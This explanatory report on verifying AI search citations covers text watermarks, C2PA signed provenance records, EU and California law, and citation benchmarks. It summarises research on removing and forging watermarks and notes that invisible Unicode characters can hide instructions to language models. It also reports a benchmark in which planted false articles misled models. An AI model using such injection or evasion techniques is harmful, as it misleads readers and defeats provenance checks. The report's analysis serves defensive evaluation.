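OpenAI's figures are the most relevant recent ones because they describe a watermark in a real product. In *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, Rijo (2026) reports that OpenAI's test detects the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 English words) when set to flag 1% of unmarked ones. The detection rate falls to 17% after a quarter of the words change. Most web articles are several times longer than 200 tokens, so the rates for whole pages should be higher.

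Length made a large difference in a simulation by Delbianco and colleagues. They built a miniature version of the tournament and replaced 10% of the tokens at random. Their test then recognised 24% of marked documents with 200 tokens and 90% of those with 3,200. The exact rates won't carry over to real products, because the simulated text lacks the structure of natural language. But an EU code of practice asks companies to mark text longer than 200 tokens, so they will mark many passages that are too short to test reliably after editing.

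Other evaluations report a ranking score, the chance that a marked text gets a higher test result than an unmarked one. As with the support checkers, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to add any of three watermarks when instructed to.

| Change to the text | Ranking score across the three watermarks |
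|---|---|
| None | 0.993 to 0.999 |
| One paraphrase | 0.873 to 0.897 |
| Three paraphrases in a row | 0.796 to 0.872 |
| Translation into French and back | 0.932 to 0.979 |

Translation did less damage than paraphrasing, perhaps because the text kept much of its original wording when it was translated back into English. The lowest score for any edit tested was about 0.60, not much better than guessing.

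A test can have a high ranking score and still miss most edited pages. In the example above, rewriting half of the 200-token page cut its z-score from 6.5 to 3.3. Pages like that would still nearly always score higher than unmarked ones, which average 0, so the ranking score would be about 0.99, but only about a quarter of them would pass the threshold of 4. *ByteMark* (2026) includes the same warning. After software deleted about 15% of words or inserted 15% more tokens, the favoured-list method and SynthID-Text both kept ranking scores above 0.95, but those scores don't show how many texts either method would have flagged.

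*DMark* (2025) reports detection rates for language models that don't have to write from left to right. With 20% of the tokens corrupted, its best method caught 83% to 88% of marked texts, while the favoured-list method caught 26% to 35%. Paraphrasing by GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model, reduced the best method's detection rate to 51%. Some researchers therefore mark whole sentences instead of single tokens, as in *AliMark* (2026), hoping the mark will survive rewording.

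Editing can also make a test's stated error rates wrong. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) set its thresholds on English text, then applied them to paraphrases and to German and French translations. It warns that the false positive rate on those texts may no longer be 1% or 5%. Missed marks are an even bigger problem. Delbianco and colleagues used unedited text to set up a simulated test that would wrongly exclude 10% of marked documents. On documents with 15% of the tokens replaced, it wrongly excluded between 80% and 99.8%. They recommend that a test return "inconclusive" when a text falls outside the test's calibration conditions.

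A website editor who rewrites a model's draft, or a publisher who translates it, will weaken the watermark even if they aren't trying to hide anything. Watermarks should therefore last best on pages that nobody has edited, like the velmora article. These can include pages that a person checked carefully and found nothing to change, such as the pharmacist's leaflet.

### Can any watermark be permanent?

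In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang and colleagues proved that strong watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions. They call a watermark strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without making the text significantly worse. Their result holds even if the attacker doesn't know the key or the method, and has only models weaker than the one that wrote the text. It depends on two assumptions:

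- The attacker can judge whether a changed text is still as good an answer to the original request.
- The attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and enough of these changes can turn one good answer into practically any other.

The proof starts from the fact that a test with few false positives can count only a small share of all possible good answers as marked. Under the second assumption, a text that keeps changing will eventually be unrelated to its starting point, so it will probably no longer be in that small share.

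The final text has to be as good as the original but doesn't have to say the same thing, so the result is more relevant to content farms than to people who want to preserve a particular message. A farm that needs an article on blood pressure may not care which article it gets. The second assumption fails for a request with only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations, but a model can't watermark that answer either.

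Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on text from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The average z-score for the favoured-list method fell from 6.2 to 1.6, and GPT-4 preferred the original texts only slightly.

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025), the main reply, tested whether the two assumptions hold in practice. In 4,555 tests, language models always identified which of two starting texts a changed text had come from, even after hundreds of changes. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% against human judgments. On average, the attacks removed the watermark from 26% of texts, or about 10% when not counting those that human reviewers thought were worse than the originals.

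These averages make watermarks look safer than they are. They cover 21 combinations of watermark and attack, some of which never removed the mark. The most successful combination removed it from 75% of texts, or 49% after the human review, and a determined attacker would presumably look for one that works. The human figures are also rough, because ten volunteers reviewed no more than 20 texts for each combination. The same results show that a text can lose its mark long before it loses all resemblance to the original, so an attacker needs to achieve less than the 4,555 tests required. Still, Harel-Canada and colleagues show that removal was harder in early 2025 than the theorem might suggest, though they acknowledge that better automatic judges could change this.

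Two of the researchers behind the impossibility result later calculated a more exact limit for a simplified type of watermark. Francati and Venturi (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, treat the mark as a string of symbols. If the symbols are 0s and 1s, no scheme can withstand changes to more than half of them, but some schemes can withstand changes to any smaller share. So a watermark can be guaranteed to survive limited changes. But the limit applies to the hidden symbols and doesn't translate directly into a number of words that an editor can change without removing the mark.

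The theorem means that a reader who finds no watermark can never rule out that a determined person removed one. As Delbianco and colleagues also point out, this doesn't make watermarks useless.

### When a mark points to the wrong author

A watermark can also appear on text the model didn't write, because people can learn enough about its pattern to forge it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, found that the test for one type of watermark accepted between 98% and 100% of forged texts.

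Someone can also change the meaning of marked text without removing the watermark. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) gives an example in which edits turn a marked passage of praise into harsh criticism, which the watermark could lead people to blame on the model. Similarly, someone could change one number in the pharmacist's leaflet so that a dose becomes ten times too high. If the leaflet has 200 tokens and each favoured list depends on one preceding token, the change affects at most two positions, and a z-score of 6.5 falls no lower than 6.2. The test would still correctly show that a model wrote the leaflet, even though the dangerous number came from a person.

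Making a watermark robust enough to survive small edits also lets it survive harmful ones. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) describes attempts to design marks that survive rewording but break when the meaning changes. *DualGuard* (2025) instead tries to detect where the original text stops and inserted text begins. It notes that a company can't see what people do to its model's text after release.

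A watermark can also mislead when no one is being dishonest. A journalist who quotes 300 words from Gemini in an article about chatbots has published watermarked text, and a test of the whole page may flag it. Using several companies' tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of five tests wrongly flags 1% of unmarked pages, and their errors are independent, at least one test will flag about 5% of those pages.

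A company needs to know its test's false positive rate. *TextSeal* (2026) uses a z-score instead of one of SynthID-Text's own detectors, a classifier trained on examples. The paper explains that, in legal or regulatory use, a false positive "can constitute a wrongful accusation of AI generation".

### Models without marks and tests without public access

A company can mark only what its own software generates. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, controls the software that chooses the words and can leave the watermark out. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing watermarks on these models is difficult. They also say that identifying text from companies that don't use watermarks requires other methods, such as AI-text detectors.

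Even the large companies don't watermark all the text their models write. OpenAI's watermark was optional for developers when it launched in October 2026, so a content farm using OpenAI's API could leave it off. Rijo reported that the company planned to mark text from ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in the EU within weeks. These watermarks don't cover pages published earlier, and AI search systems will keep citing many of those pages for years.

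Readers also need access to a test. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe two ways to provide one. A company can publish everything needed to run the test, which lets anyone check a page but makes the mark much easier to remove or forge. Or it can keep the key secret and run the test itself, so outsiders must ask the company and trust its answer. The company then has to watch for people who submit many slightly different versions of one text to learn how the mark works. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers have also proposed signatures within the text that anyone can verify. The products from Google and OpenAI don't offer these to readers.

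*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) found that the test for Gemini's watermark gave outsiders a yes or no but no score, so a reader couldn't tell a clear result from one that barely passed the threshold. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* says that access to its test will start with researchers. Unlike readers, Google holds the key to Gemini's watermark, and it also runs AI Overviews, so it could test a page before citing it.

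### Reading a result

Suppose a reader can test 1,000 cited pages for one company's watermark, and about 200 of them are machine-written, the same share as in the audit of four AI search systems. Assume that 100 of those came from this company's model and carry its watermark, and that the test has the error rates reported for OpenAI's 200-token passages. If nobody has edited the text, the test flags 80 of the 100 watermarked pages, about one of the other 100 machine-written pages, and about eight of the roughly 800 human-written ones.

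| Condition of the marked pages | Chance that a flagged page is machine-written | Chance that an unflagged page is machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 91% | 13% |
| A quarter of the words changed | 69% | 19% |

Before the test, every page had a 20% chance of being machine-written. A positive result raises that chance a lot, but a negative one hardly lowers it if the text has been edited. Longer pages would give clearer results in both columns, but even a perfect test would not flag the 100 machine-written pages that lack this watermark, so 11% of the unflagged pages would still be machine-written.

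If a test finds a company's watermark in a page, a fairly long stretch of the page probably came from that company's model. The result doesn't show whether the claims came from the model or whether anyone checked them. It is most useful when the same company's model also wrote the answer that cites the page, because the page may then do almost nothing to confirm the answer.

A negative result means only that the test didn't find one company's watermark. The page may still have come from another company's model, or from the same model before the company began marking its output, or an editor may have changed too many words for the test to detect the mark. If the owner of the velmora shop had used a downloaded model without a watermark, every company's test on the article would normally be negative.

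## Can signed provenance records show where a cited page came from?

The maker or publisher of a file can attach a provenance record, which is signed data stating who made the file and with what tools. A watermark test instead checks for a trace that one company's model left in a text. If the hospital signed the pharmacist's leaflet, a reader could confirm that it came from the hospital and that nobody had changed a dose since.

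The main standard for signed provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and its records are usually called Content Credentials. Most of the standard deals with photographs, video and sound, although most AI citations point to text. Version 2.3 of the specification, which C2PA (2026) published in January, added support for plain text, and version 2.4 added methods for web pages. A photograph is still the easiest example of how a record works.

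### What a record contains

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard. The camera builds the record as follows:

1. It writes assertions, which are separate statements about the picture, such as the camera's details, the location and a small preview image.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that depends on the picture's data, and adds the hash as another assertion. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash.
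3. It lists the assertions in a claim.
4. It signs the claim with a secret key and attaches a certificate that identifies the key's holder.

The camera stores the whole package inside the image file. One assertion must record whether the software created the file or opened an existing one for editing, and C2PA's implementation guidance explains how to declare that a picture came from an AI model.

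To use a provenance record, a reader needs checking software called a validator. The validator recalculates the hash, tests the signature and can check whether the certificate's issuer has revoked it. It then grades the record according to the specification. A record is valid if its signature matches, its certificate was in date and the validator has not found the certificate to be revoked. A valid record is also trusted if the certificate's issuer is on a trust list. Anyone can make a certificate, so the owner of the velmora shop could produce a valid record, but a validator should not grade it as trusted.

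Even a trusted record that shows what kind of camera took a picture may not name the photographer or the newspaper. *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft standard, explains that C2PA's own trust list covers issuers that certify hardware and software, so the signature usually belongs to the company that made the tool. To identify the people or organisations involved, the draft adds a separate signed statement in which a person or organisation proves control of a digital identity and describes their part in making the file.

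The signer also doesn't vouch for everything in the file. Cameras often write a location into a photo's ordinary metadata, and the hash can protect that location from later changes. But under the specification, the signer vouches for the location's accuracy only if it appears among the assertions the signer created. A reader who doesn't know this could think the signer vouches for any location in the file.

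### From the camera to a copied page

Back at the newspaper, an editor crops the flood picture. The editing software checks the camera's record, keeps it, and adds a second record with the crop, a new hash and a new signature. A reader can then see both stages. The newspaper's website makes smaller versions of the picture for phones. The hash doesn't match these copies, so the publishing system has to sign each one again.

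*Drupal and C2PA* (Pagano, 2026) describes three add-ons for Drupal, a widely used system for running websites. The first reads an uploaded image's provenance record and suggests how to classify any use of AI. The second stores the classification the editor chooses and writes a visible label. The third signs the published copies of the image, with the editor's declaration included.

If somebody takes a screenshot of the picture, the new file has no record. Software can recover the original record using what the standard calls a soft binding. The newspaper can put an invisible watermark in the picture, or calculate a fingerprint from how the picture looks, and store the record in a database where software can look it up from the screenshot. Digimarc, which sells watermarks, describes a common interface that lets different companies' marks work with such databases. A watermark or fingerprint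 only matches pictures approximately, so the recovered record shows which picture the screenshot probably came from. It can't show that the screenshot is unaltered, and the specification forbids using a soft binding for that purpose.

Six months later, another site republishes the signed picture above a story about a flood in a different country. The record still passes every test because the picture hasn't changed. A careful reader might notice the original date or location in the record, but nobody signed the new caption, and the validator won't report that the caption is false.

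A trusted record therefore shows that the holder of a particular key signed this content and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. It does not show that the content is true. C2PA's guiding principles rule out judging whether the information in a record is good or bad. If the medical journal *Cureus* had signed its article on dark circles under the eyes, the record would have been valid even though the article cited a preprint about the invented disease. A signed record for that preprint would have been valid too.

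### How far the standard covers text

The newspaper also publishes a 600-word article about the flood. Version 2.4 offers three ways to sign it, and Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* supports them. Encypher wrote C2PA's text specification and sells signing services, so it would benefit if these methods were widely used.

| Method | Where the record goes | What happens when a reader copies the visible text |
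|---|---|---|
| HTML | In the page's header, or in a separate file that the header links to | The record stays behind |
| Comment block | In a comment or an introductory block of a file such as source code or Markdown | The record stays behind unless the reader copies the underlying file |
| Invisible characters | At the end of the text | The record comes along if the copy includes the end and no software strips it |

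The last method uses 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, which normally make software draw the preceding character in a different style. A byte has 256 possible values, so each selector can stand for one value, and the software writes the whole record as a string of selectors. One example record in the specification is 4,213 bytes long. The flood article has about 3,600 characters, so a record of that size would add more characters than the article itself contains.

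When someone pastes a complete article into an email, the record can be copied with it, and the hash will match if the email program doesn't change the text. But people usually quote only a sentence or two. A sentence copied from the middle won't include the record. Copying the last paragraph will include it, but the hash won't match because it covers the full article. Correcting a typo also breaks the match. If an AI search system paraphrases the article, the reader has nothing to check until they open the page.

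The method also has opponents among the people who maintain Unicode, the standard that gives every character its code. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, told the Unicode committee that C2PA uses valid characters in a way the standard doesn't allow. According to the Unicode Consortium's minutes from January 2026, the committee discussed fragility, security and conformance at length, then recommended a formal liaison with C2PA. The minutes name Leonard Rosenthol as the liaison officer.

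In March, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) proposed in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* that software should display misplaced selectors with the symbol for a missing character. A reader of the signed flood article would then see thousands of these symbols at the end. The proposal is meant to improve security, because invisible characters can hide instructions to a language model. This is a danger for AI search, which puts the text of unknown pages into a model's input. A company that protects its system by deleting invisible characters will also delete these provenance records. According to the Unicode 18.0 beta, the wording on variation sequences will become clearer, but that doesn't settle whether software will start displaying the characters.

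The HTML method avoids these problems for web pages. The documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library, recommends it for HTML and notes that the specification reserves invisible characters for cases where nothing else is feasible. An AI search system could check the HTML record when it fetches a page, before it extracts the text. However, many web pages change on every visit. Version 2.3 lets this kind of hash leave out only the record itself and certain metadata. If the same rule applies to HTML, a page that shows a different advertisement each time would fail the check unless the publisher signed every version.

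None of the methods connects the article to a rewritten copy. If a content farm has a model reword the flood article, the copy has a different hash and no record. The farm can also sign the copy, and a validator will then confirm where it was signed but won't show that a reporter elsewhere did the work.

### Failures of cameras, validators and platforms

Nikon added C2PA records to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. Within about a week, photographer Adam Horshack had made the camera sign a picture it hadn't taken, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. He copied a file from a camera without C2PA to the memory card, then used the Z6 III's multiple-exposure function to combine it with a black frame. The camera signed the result as its own photograph. Horshack didn't have to break the encryption, because the flaw was in which images the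 camera would sign.

Nikon suspended the service and revoked every signature issued until then, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Photographers who had used the function honestly lost their records too. But other checking sites continued to accept the false pictures, heise online's *Photo news* reported. The January 2026 specification still allows this, because it treats a skipped revocation check or a failure to reach the issuer's service as information, not as a validation failure, so the record can still count as valid.

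A year later, in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) published an AI-generated picture with a record identifying it as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app. The app had the highest security rating that C2PA's testing programme currently defines. Its protection depends on the phone's owner being unable to take full control of the operating system, and Buchanan used known flaws to take that control. He argues that nobody can realistically repair the phones already in use. The demonstration means that a camera's signature is weaker evidence than its rating suggests, though it doesn't show how often people forge records.

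YouTube also labelled a video of Buchanan's as "captured with a camera" when it wasn't. A platform that shows records will show forged ones too. Other platforms have failed by showing nothing. In October 2025, the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. The test used only one video and was more than a year ago, so the platforms' practices may have changed. TikTok, for example, has since joined C2PA's steering committee, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

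Many products can now produce or read provenance records. Adobe announced support in Photoshop in 2021 and Google did so for the Pixel 10 in 2025, according to Wikipedia's article *Content Credentials*. Anthropic's *Check if content is made with Claude* lets anyone upload a file, including common image and video types, to look for signs that Claude made it. C2PA describes the spread of its records as a global movement that reaches millions of users. That figure counts people who can attach a record, not the share of published files that still have one when a reader sees them. There seems to be no count of that share for the web articles that AI systems cite, but it is probably tiny because the methods for signing text are less than a year old.

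### What the law requires

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, companies that make generative systems (providers) must mark the systems' output, including text, in a form that software can detect. Organisations that use the systems (deployers) must disclose that a model generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Providers may have longer to mark the output of systems already on the market by then, an extension the Commission proposed in November 2025.

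Under the Act, a publisher doesn't have to label a machine-written text if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Even if the rule covers the pharmacist's leaflet, the hospital can leave off the label, because the pharmacist checked every figure and the hospital answers for the result. The velmora shop can't use this exception, because the owner never read the article. But the shop may not need a label either, because it is debatable whether an advertisement for a supplement informs the public on a matter of public interest.

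The exception makes sense if the aim is accountability, but it makes a missing label hard to interpret. A person may have written the page, a model may have written it and an editor approved it after a quick look, or the publisher may have ignored the law.

The exception also applies only to the visible label. The provider's duty to mark text is separate, so an article that needs no label may still contain a watermark. That duty has its own exception for tools that help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied.

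Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice that fills in the details, and the Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026. The final code covers text (European Commission, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*), although Constable and Hadley had reported in January that Microsoft, at least, would argue for leaving plain text out of enforcement. The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes the final code as less prescriptive than the first draft in some respects, but more detailed on technical requirements and labels.

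The code only encourages platforms to keep the marks in uploaded files. Another law firm, Slaughter and May, notes that it may be hard to say who is liable if somebody strips a mark from a deepfake and spreads it. Pagano reads the Act as requiring publishers to use the visible label, with a C2PA signature as extra evidence. The English version of his own article has a tag in its source code stating that AI translated it and that no disclosure was required. The tag isn't separately signed, so readers have only his word for it, but it does distinguish the machine's wording from the author's claims.

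California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day, 2 August 2026, after the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed it from January. It requires companies whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users to offer the public a free tool for checking whether their system made or altered a file. The Act covers images, video and audio, as the National Law Review explains, so it doesn't help readers check a cited article's text.

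From 1 January 2027, large online platforms in California will have to detect standard provenance data and show it to users instead of removing it, according to CalMatters' *AB 853*. These platforms include stand-alone search engines with more than two million monthly users. A search engine may therefore soon have to tell readers that a picture came from a model without telling them anything about the article beside it. Makers of cameras and other recording devices will have duties starting in 2028.

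### Proving origin instead of marking machine output

Both laws focus mostly on marking what machines produce, but content farms don't want the mark and can easily avoid it. A newspaper, by contrast, wants readers to know that an article is its own, so it has good reason to protect the signature. Some people in journalism now see proof of origin as the main use of C2PA. Kodera's *AI Disinformation Spreading in Ukraine* (2026, in Japanese) draws on the wartime experience of Ukraine's public broadcaster to argue that the standard's role is shifting from exposing fakes to authenticating real footage.

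Proof of origin also avoids a problem with labels, which tend to treat every use of AI alike. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, objects that a mark meaning "some AI was used" groups non-native speakers and disabled people who get help with their writing with deceptive publishers. A reader would learn more about the leaflet from the hospital's signature than from a label, because the signature identifies who is responsible for a wrong dose.

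A signature on a text can prove only which person or institution published it. Nothing links a sentence to a human writer the way a camera's sensor links a picture to something in front of the lens, and people find ways around even the sensor. A reporter can paste a model's paragraph into the newspaper's publishing system, and the system will sign it like any other. Proposals to certify text as human-written therefore depend on trusting the publisher's declaration.

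Signing keys can change hands as well. When Brown Brothers Media bought struggling news sites and filled them with machine-written articles, it would presumably have acquired any signing arrangements along with the names. Whoever maintains a trust list of publishers would have to notice the sale. The specification allows for such lists, and the IPTC, a news industry standards body, maintains one for verified news publishers.

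When readers open a page on the publisher's own site, the browser already verifies its origin by checking the site's certificate and confirming that the connection leads to the address shown. A signature is more useful when the article appears in an archive or on another site. It can also include a time-stamp from an outside service, which would stop a publisher from rewriting a 2026 article in 2028 and passing off the new version as the one it signed in 2026. A signature adds much less when a reader follows a citation to the publisher's site and the current article is unaltered.

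Until many publishers sign their articles, readers can learn almost nothing from a missing record. Suppose 200 of 1,000 cited pages are machine-written and have no record, while some of the other 800 have one.

| Share of the other 800 pages with a record | Pages without a record | Chance that a page without a record is machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20% |
| 5% | 960 | 21% |
| 50% | 600 | 33% |
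| 90% | 280 | 71% |

The promising result in the last row assumes that content farms never sign anything, but they would start as soon as readers or search systems rewarded signatures. Even if the method worked, readers would suspect the 80 honest pages without a record, which would probably come from small sites, old archives and people who can't safely identify themselves.

The human rights group WITNESS, whose report Masnick discusses, describes a documentary filmmaker who installs production software with C2PA because her distributors require it. She enters her name, email address and country during setup. Later she wants to anonymously give a reporter footage of a company's wrongdoing. The standard lets an editor remove individual assertions from an earlier record, as long as the new record states that something is missing, but to protect her, the reporter first has to know that her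 details may be in the file.

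## How should citation tests and checking habits change?

A citation can fail in at least five ways, and each needs a different check.

| Failure | Check that catches it | Can a reader do it? | Do tests of AI search measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page doesn't exist | Opening the link | Yes, in seconds | Yes |
| The page doesn't support the claim | Comparing the page with the answer | Yes, in a few minutes | Yes |
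| The model answered from memory and added the citation afterwards | Changing a fact on the page and asking again | No, because it requires control of the model's input | In a few experiments |
| Several pages copied the claim from one origin | Tracing where each page got the claim | Sometimes | In a few experiments |
| A model made up the claim on the page | Looking for the trial, document or witness behind the claim | Sometimes | Rarely |

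An answer based on the shop's article about velmora root would get full marks on most existing tests. The article exists and contains the dose, duration and result in the answer, so ALCE, the benchmark that scores support with software, would give the sentence 1 for recall and 1 for precision. The model has no other figure for the dose, so if researchers changed it on the page, the answer would probably change too, and the citation would pass a test of faithfulness.

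A more useful answer would say that the only source is a page by the seller and that the search found no trial. This answer would lose points on ALCE, because no page supports the sentence "the search found no trial".

### Scoring the source as well as the link

Researchers have built benchmarks that grade the cited page itself. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score 3,996 sources from 12 systems on eight qualities, including factual accuracy, neutrality, freshness and whether the page names its author and owner. GPT-5 cited the best sources overall. A search tool from Gensee, a company one of the researchers is affiliated with, came third.

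Two graduate students graded 45 pages by hand to test the scoring model. Jin and colleagues say the model's scores stayed within half a point of the students' on every quality, but their table shows an average error of 0.91 points for freshness on the five-point scale. The examples in the model's instructions came from the same 45 pages, so its errors on new pages may be larger.

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, scored far more citations, 761,495 in all, from ten models answering questions from Stack Exchange forums. They used another language model to score each citation on three things:

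- **Fidelity:** whether the sentence reflects the cited page.
- **Suitability:** whether this type of publication is credible for the subject. A personal blog may do for a cooking question but not for a medical one.
- **Alignment:** whether the page's purpose fits the question. An advertisement cited for a factual question fails.

About 30.6% of the citations failed on fidelity, 27.1% on suitability and 5.1% on alignment. The published breakdown implies that roughly three in ten of the citations that passed on fidelity came from an unsuitable type of source, and a test that checked only whether sources support the claims would have approved them all.

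No model did well on both main measures. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources 42.3% of the time. A Claude Haiku model misrepresented its sources only 12.3% of the time but cited unsuitable ones 30.1% of the time. Seo and colleagues call this a trade-off, but the pattern is loose, since Claude Haiku ranked sixth of ten on suitability. The misrepresentation rates may be too high, because the researchers compared each sentence with one page at a time. A sentence that takes half its content from each of two pages could score badly against both.

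Both benchmarks would probably penalise the velmora article, since a shop published it and the question is medical. They would be less likely to penalise the *Cureus* article that mentioned bixonimania, because its false claim was in one sentence and they grade the whole page or the type of publisher. *AuthorityBench*, a 2026 benchmark, tests models on the related skill of judging a source's authority, but an authoritative source can still repeat an invented claim.

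### Matched true and false pages

Grading pages by their features also can't show whether a system selects true pages or just human-written ones. To find out, researchers could test it on four versions of each page, with a person and a machine each writing one true version and one false one. All four would have the same length, layout and type of site. A system that simply avoids machine-written text would reject the true machine-written page and accept the false human-written one.

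No benchmark seems to do this with a complete search system. The experiment by Chen, Jin and colleagues came close, but its models only rated passages that the researchers gave them.

The benchmark in *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) is the closest thing to a matched test. GPT-5 wrote 15,476 articles for 77 websites, some reliable and some not, about people and events that don't exist. The tested models couldn't answer the 587 questions from memory, and they couldn't spot false pages by looking for machine writing, because a model had written everything. Each model could search and read without limit. In half the runs, the researchers put one false article, written for that question, at the top of the first search results.

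| Who answered | Correct with ordinary results | Correct with one false article at the top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| People | 98% | 93% |

GPT-5 searched about as much with the false article present as without it, averaging 6.6 searches and page requests compared with 6.5. The models also remained confident in their wrong answers.

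The planting experiments mostly involved topics that no other page covered, so they left open what happens when other pages contradict a false one. These results bear on that question, because several true articles usually contradicted the false one and the models had access to all of them. But Shah and Ozgur forced the false article into first place, whereas a real publisher would have to get it there. They also used a simple prompt and models from 2025 or earlier, so current systems may do much better. The human figures come from a small sample in one of the four worlds, and mainly show that the questions were answerable.

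According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models adopt a source's error more often when it matches a wrong answer they already find plausible. A test that inserts an arbitrary wrong number could therefore make a system look safer than it is. A realistic test of machine-written pages should use a false page containing the mistake that a similar model would make from memory.

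### Counting sources by common origin

Five cited pages are stronger evidence than one only if their writers got the information independently. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested whether models account for this. They made up false claims about fictional people and presented the claims as news reports from fictional outlets. They then asked four models to judge whether each claim was true or false.

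| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that all came from one story | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Each percentage is the share of 80 false claims that a model accepted. A model that counted origins would accept three copies about as often as one report. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted three copies far more often than one report, and the note made no significant difference to either model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's increase from 64% to 76% could be due to chance. With the note, it accepted no claims, not even true ones presented in the same way. It apparently treated the note as a warning, although three copies of a story should still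 count as one report.

Metales and colleagues then tried removing the copies, so that the model received only the earliest report from each group. Software that compares wording recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 articles that language models had reworded. They therefore added a second test, which treats the later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, dates, numbers and quotations are new. This test caught between 81% and 91% of the reworded articles, depending on which model had reworded them, and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports.

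The researchers inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran both methods on them. When phi4 was given every report, it accepted between 57% and 67% of the false claims. When it was given one report per group, it accepted 9% if the others were copies, 14% if they were rewrites, and 34% if the rewriting model had added invented details. Using one report per group also reduced acceptance of true claims, by only 2.4 percentage points for phi4 but by 10 points for Llama 3.2.

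This is good evidence that counting by origin can work, but mainly when one article is a rewrite of another. When people wrote both articles from the same press release or interview, the second test detected only 17% of the pairs, because journalists add their own material. The test would probably have classed the *Cureus* article as independent of the bixonimania preprint, since the doctors had their own 250 patients. Software would have to trace each claim separately to catch that case. Neither method would catch publishers who agree on a false claim without copying each other.

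Medical reviewers already count this way. The Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing medical research, tells them to link papers on the same study and treat the study as the unit of evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that language models gave too much credit to several papers from one trial even when they could recognise that the papers were connected. This finding, like the results with the note, suggests that telling a model where its sources came from may not be enough. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) compares several remedies, including removing duplicates and giving related sources less weight, against the exact answer from Bayes' rule. A benchmark for search systems could use the same standard.

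### Rewarding the original record or an honest gap

Benchmarks could also reward a system for citing the original record, such as a trial report, court decision or official table, rather than a page that summarises it. This is still largely a proposal. SourceBench gives its top accuracy score to pages whose claims have citations, preferably to primary sources, but it doesn't test whether the system went on to find those sources. To measure that, researchers would have to identify the original record for each question in advance.

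For some questions there is no such record, and the system should say so. Shah and Ozgur recommend rewarding systems that decline to answer when the evidence is poor. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, declining scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *k* points. A system that is correct with probability *p* then gains by answering only if:

*p* > *k* ÷ (1 + *k*)

If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, a system will score better by guessing than by declining to answer. If a wrong answer loses 4 points, the system should answer only when it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. But a simple refusal isn't very helpful. For a question about velmora root, the best answer would describe the seller's claim, say who made it and report that no trial was found. That answer should score as well as a correct answer on a well-documented subject. The test set would also need many questions with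 good sources, or a system could score well by calling all evidence weak.

Companies would probably use such scores to train their systems, which could then learn to find pages that merely look convincing, as Nakano and colleagues warned about WebGPT. A content farm can easily format an invented trial to look like a real trial report.

### Checkers that share the model's errors

All of these benchmarks use language models as judges, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of pages. A judge can miss errors if it makes the same mistakes as the system it is judging. Suppose a system makes 100 wrong claims. A judge that catches 80% of errors, whatever their origin, misses 20. If the judge makes the same mistake as the system on 50 of the claims, it misses those 50 and 20% of the other 50, for a total of 60.

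Using another company's model helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Shared mistakes matter less when the judge has an answer key. Shah and Ozgur gave their judge, Claude Opus 4.1, the correct answer to every question, so it only had to compare two short texts. The judge in SourceBench has to score a page's accuracy without a key. If the page makes a false claim about an obscure subject, the judge may have no information that contradicts it.

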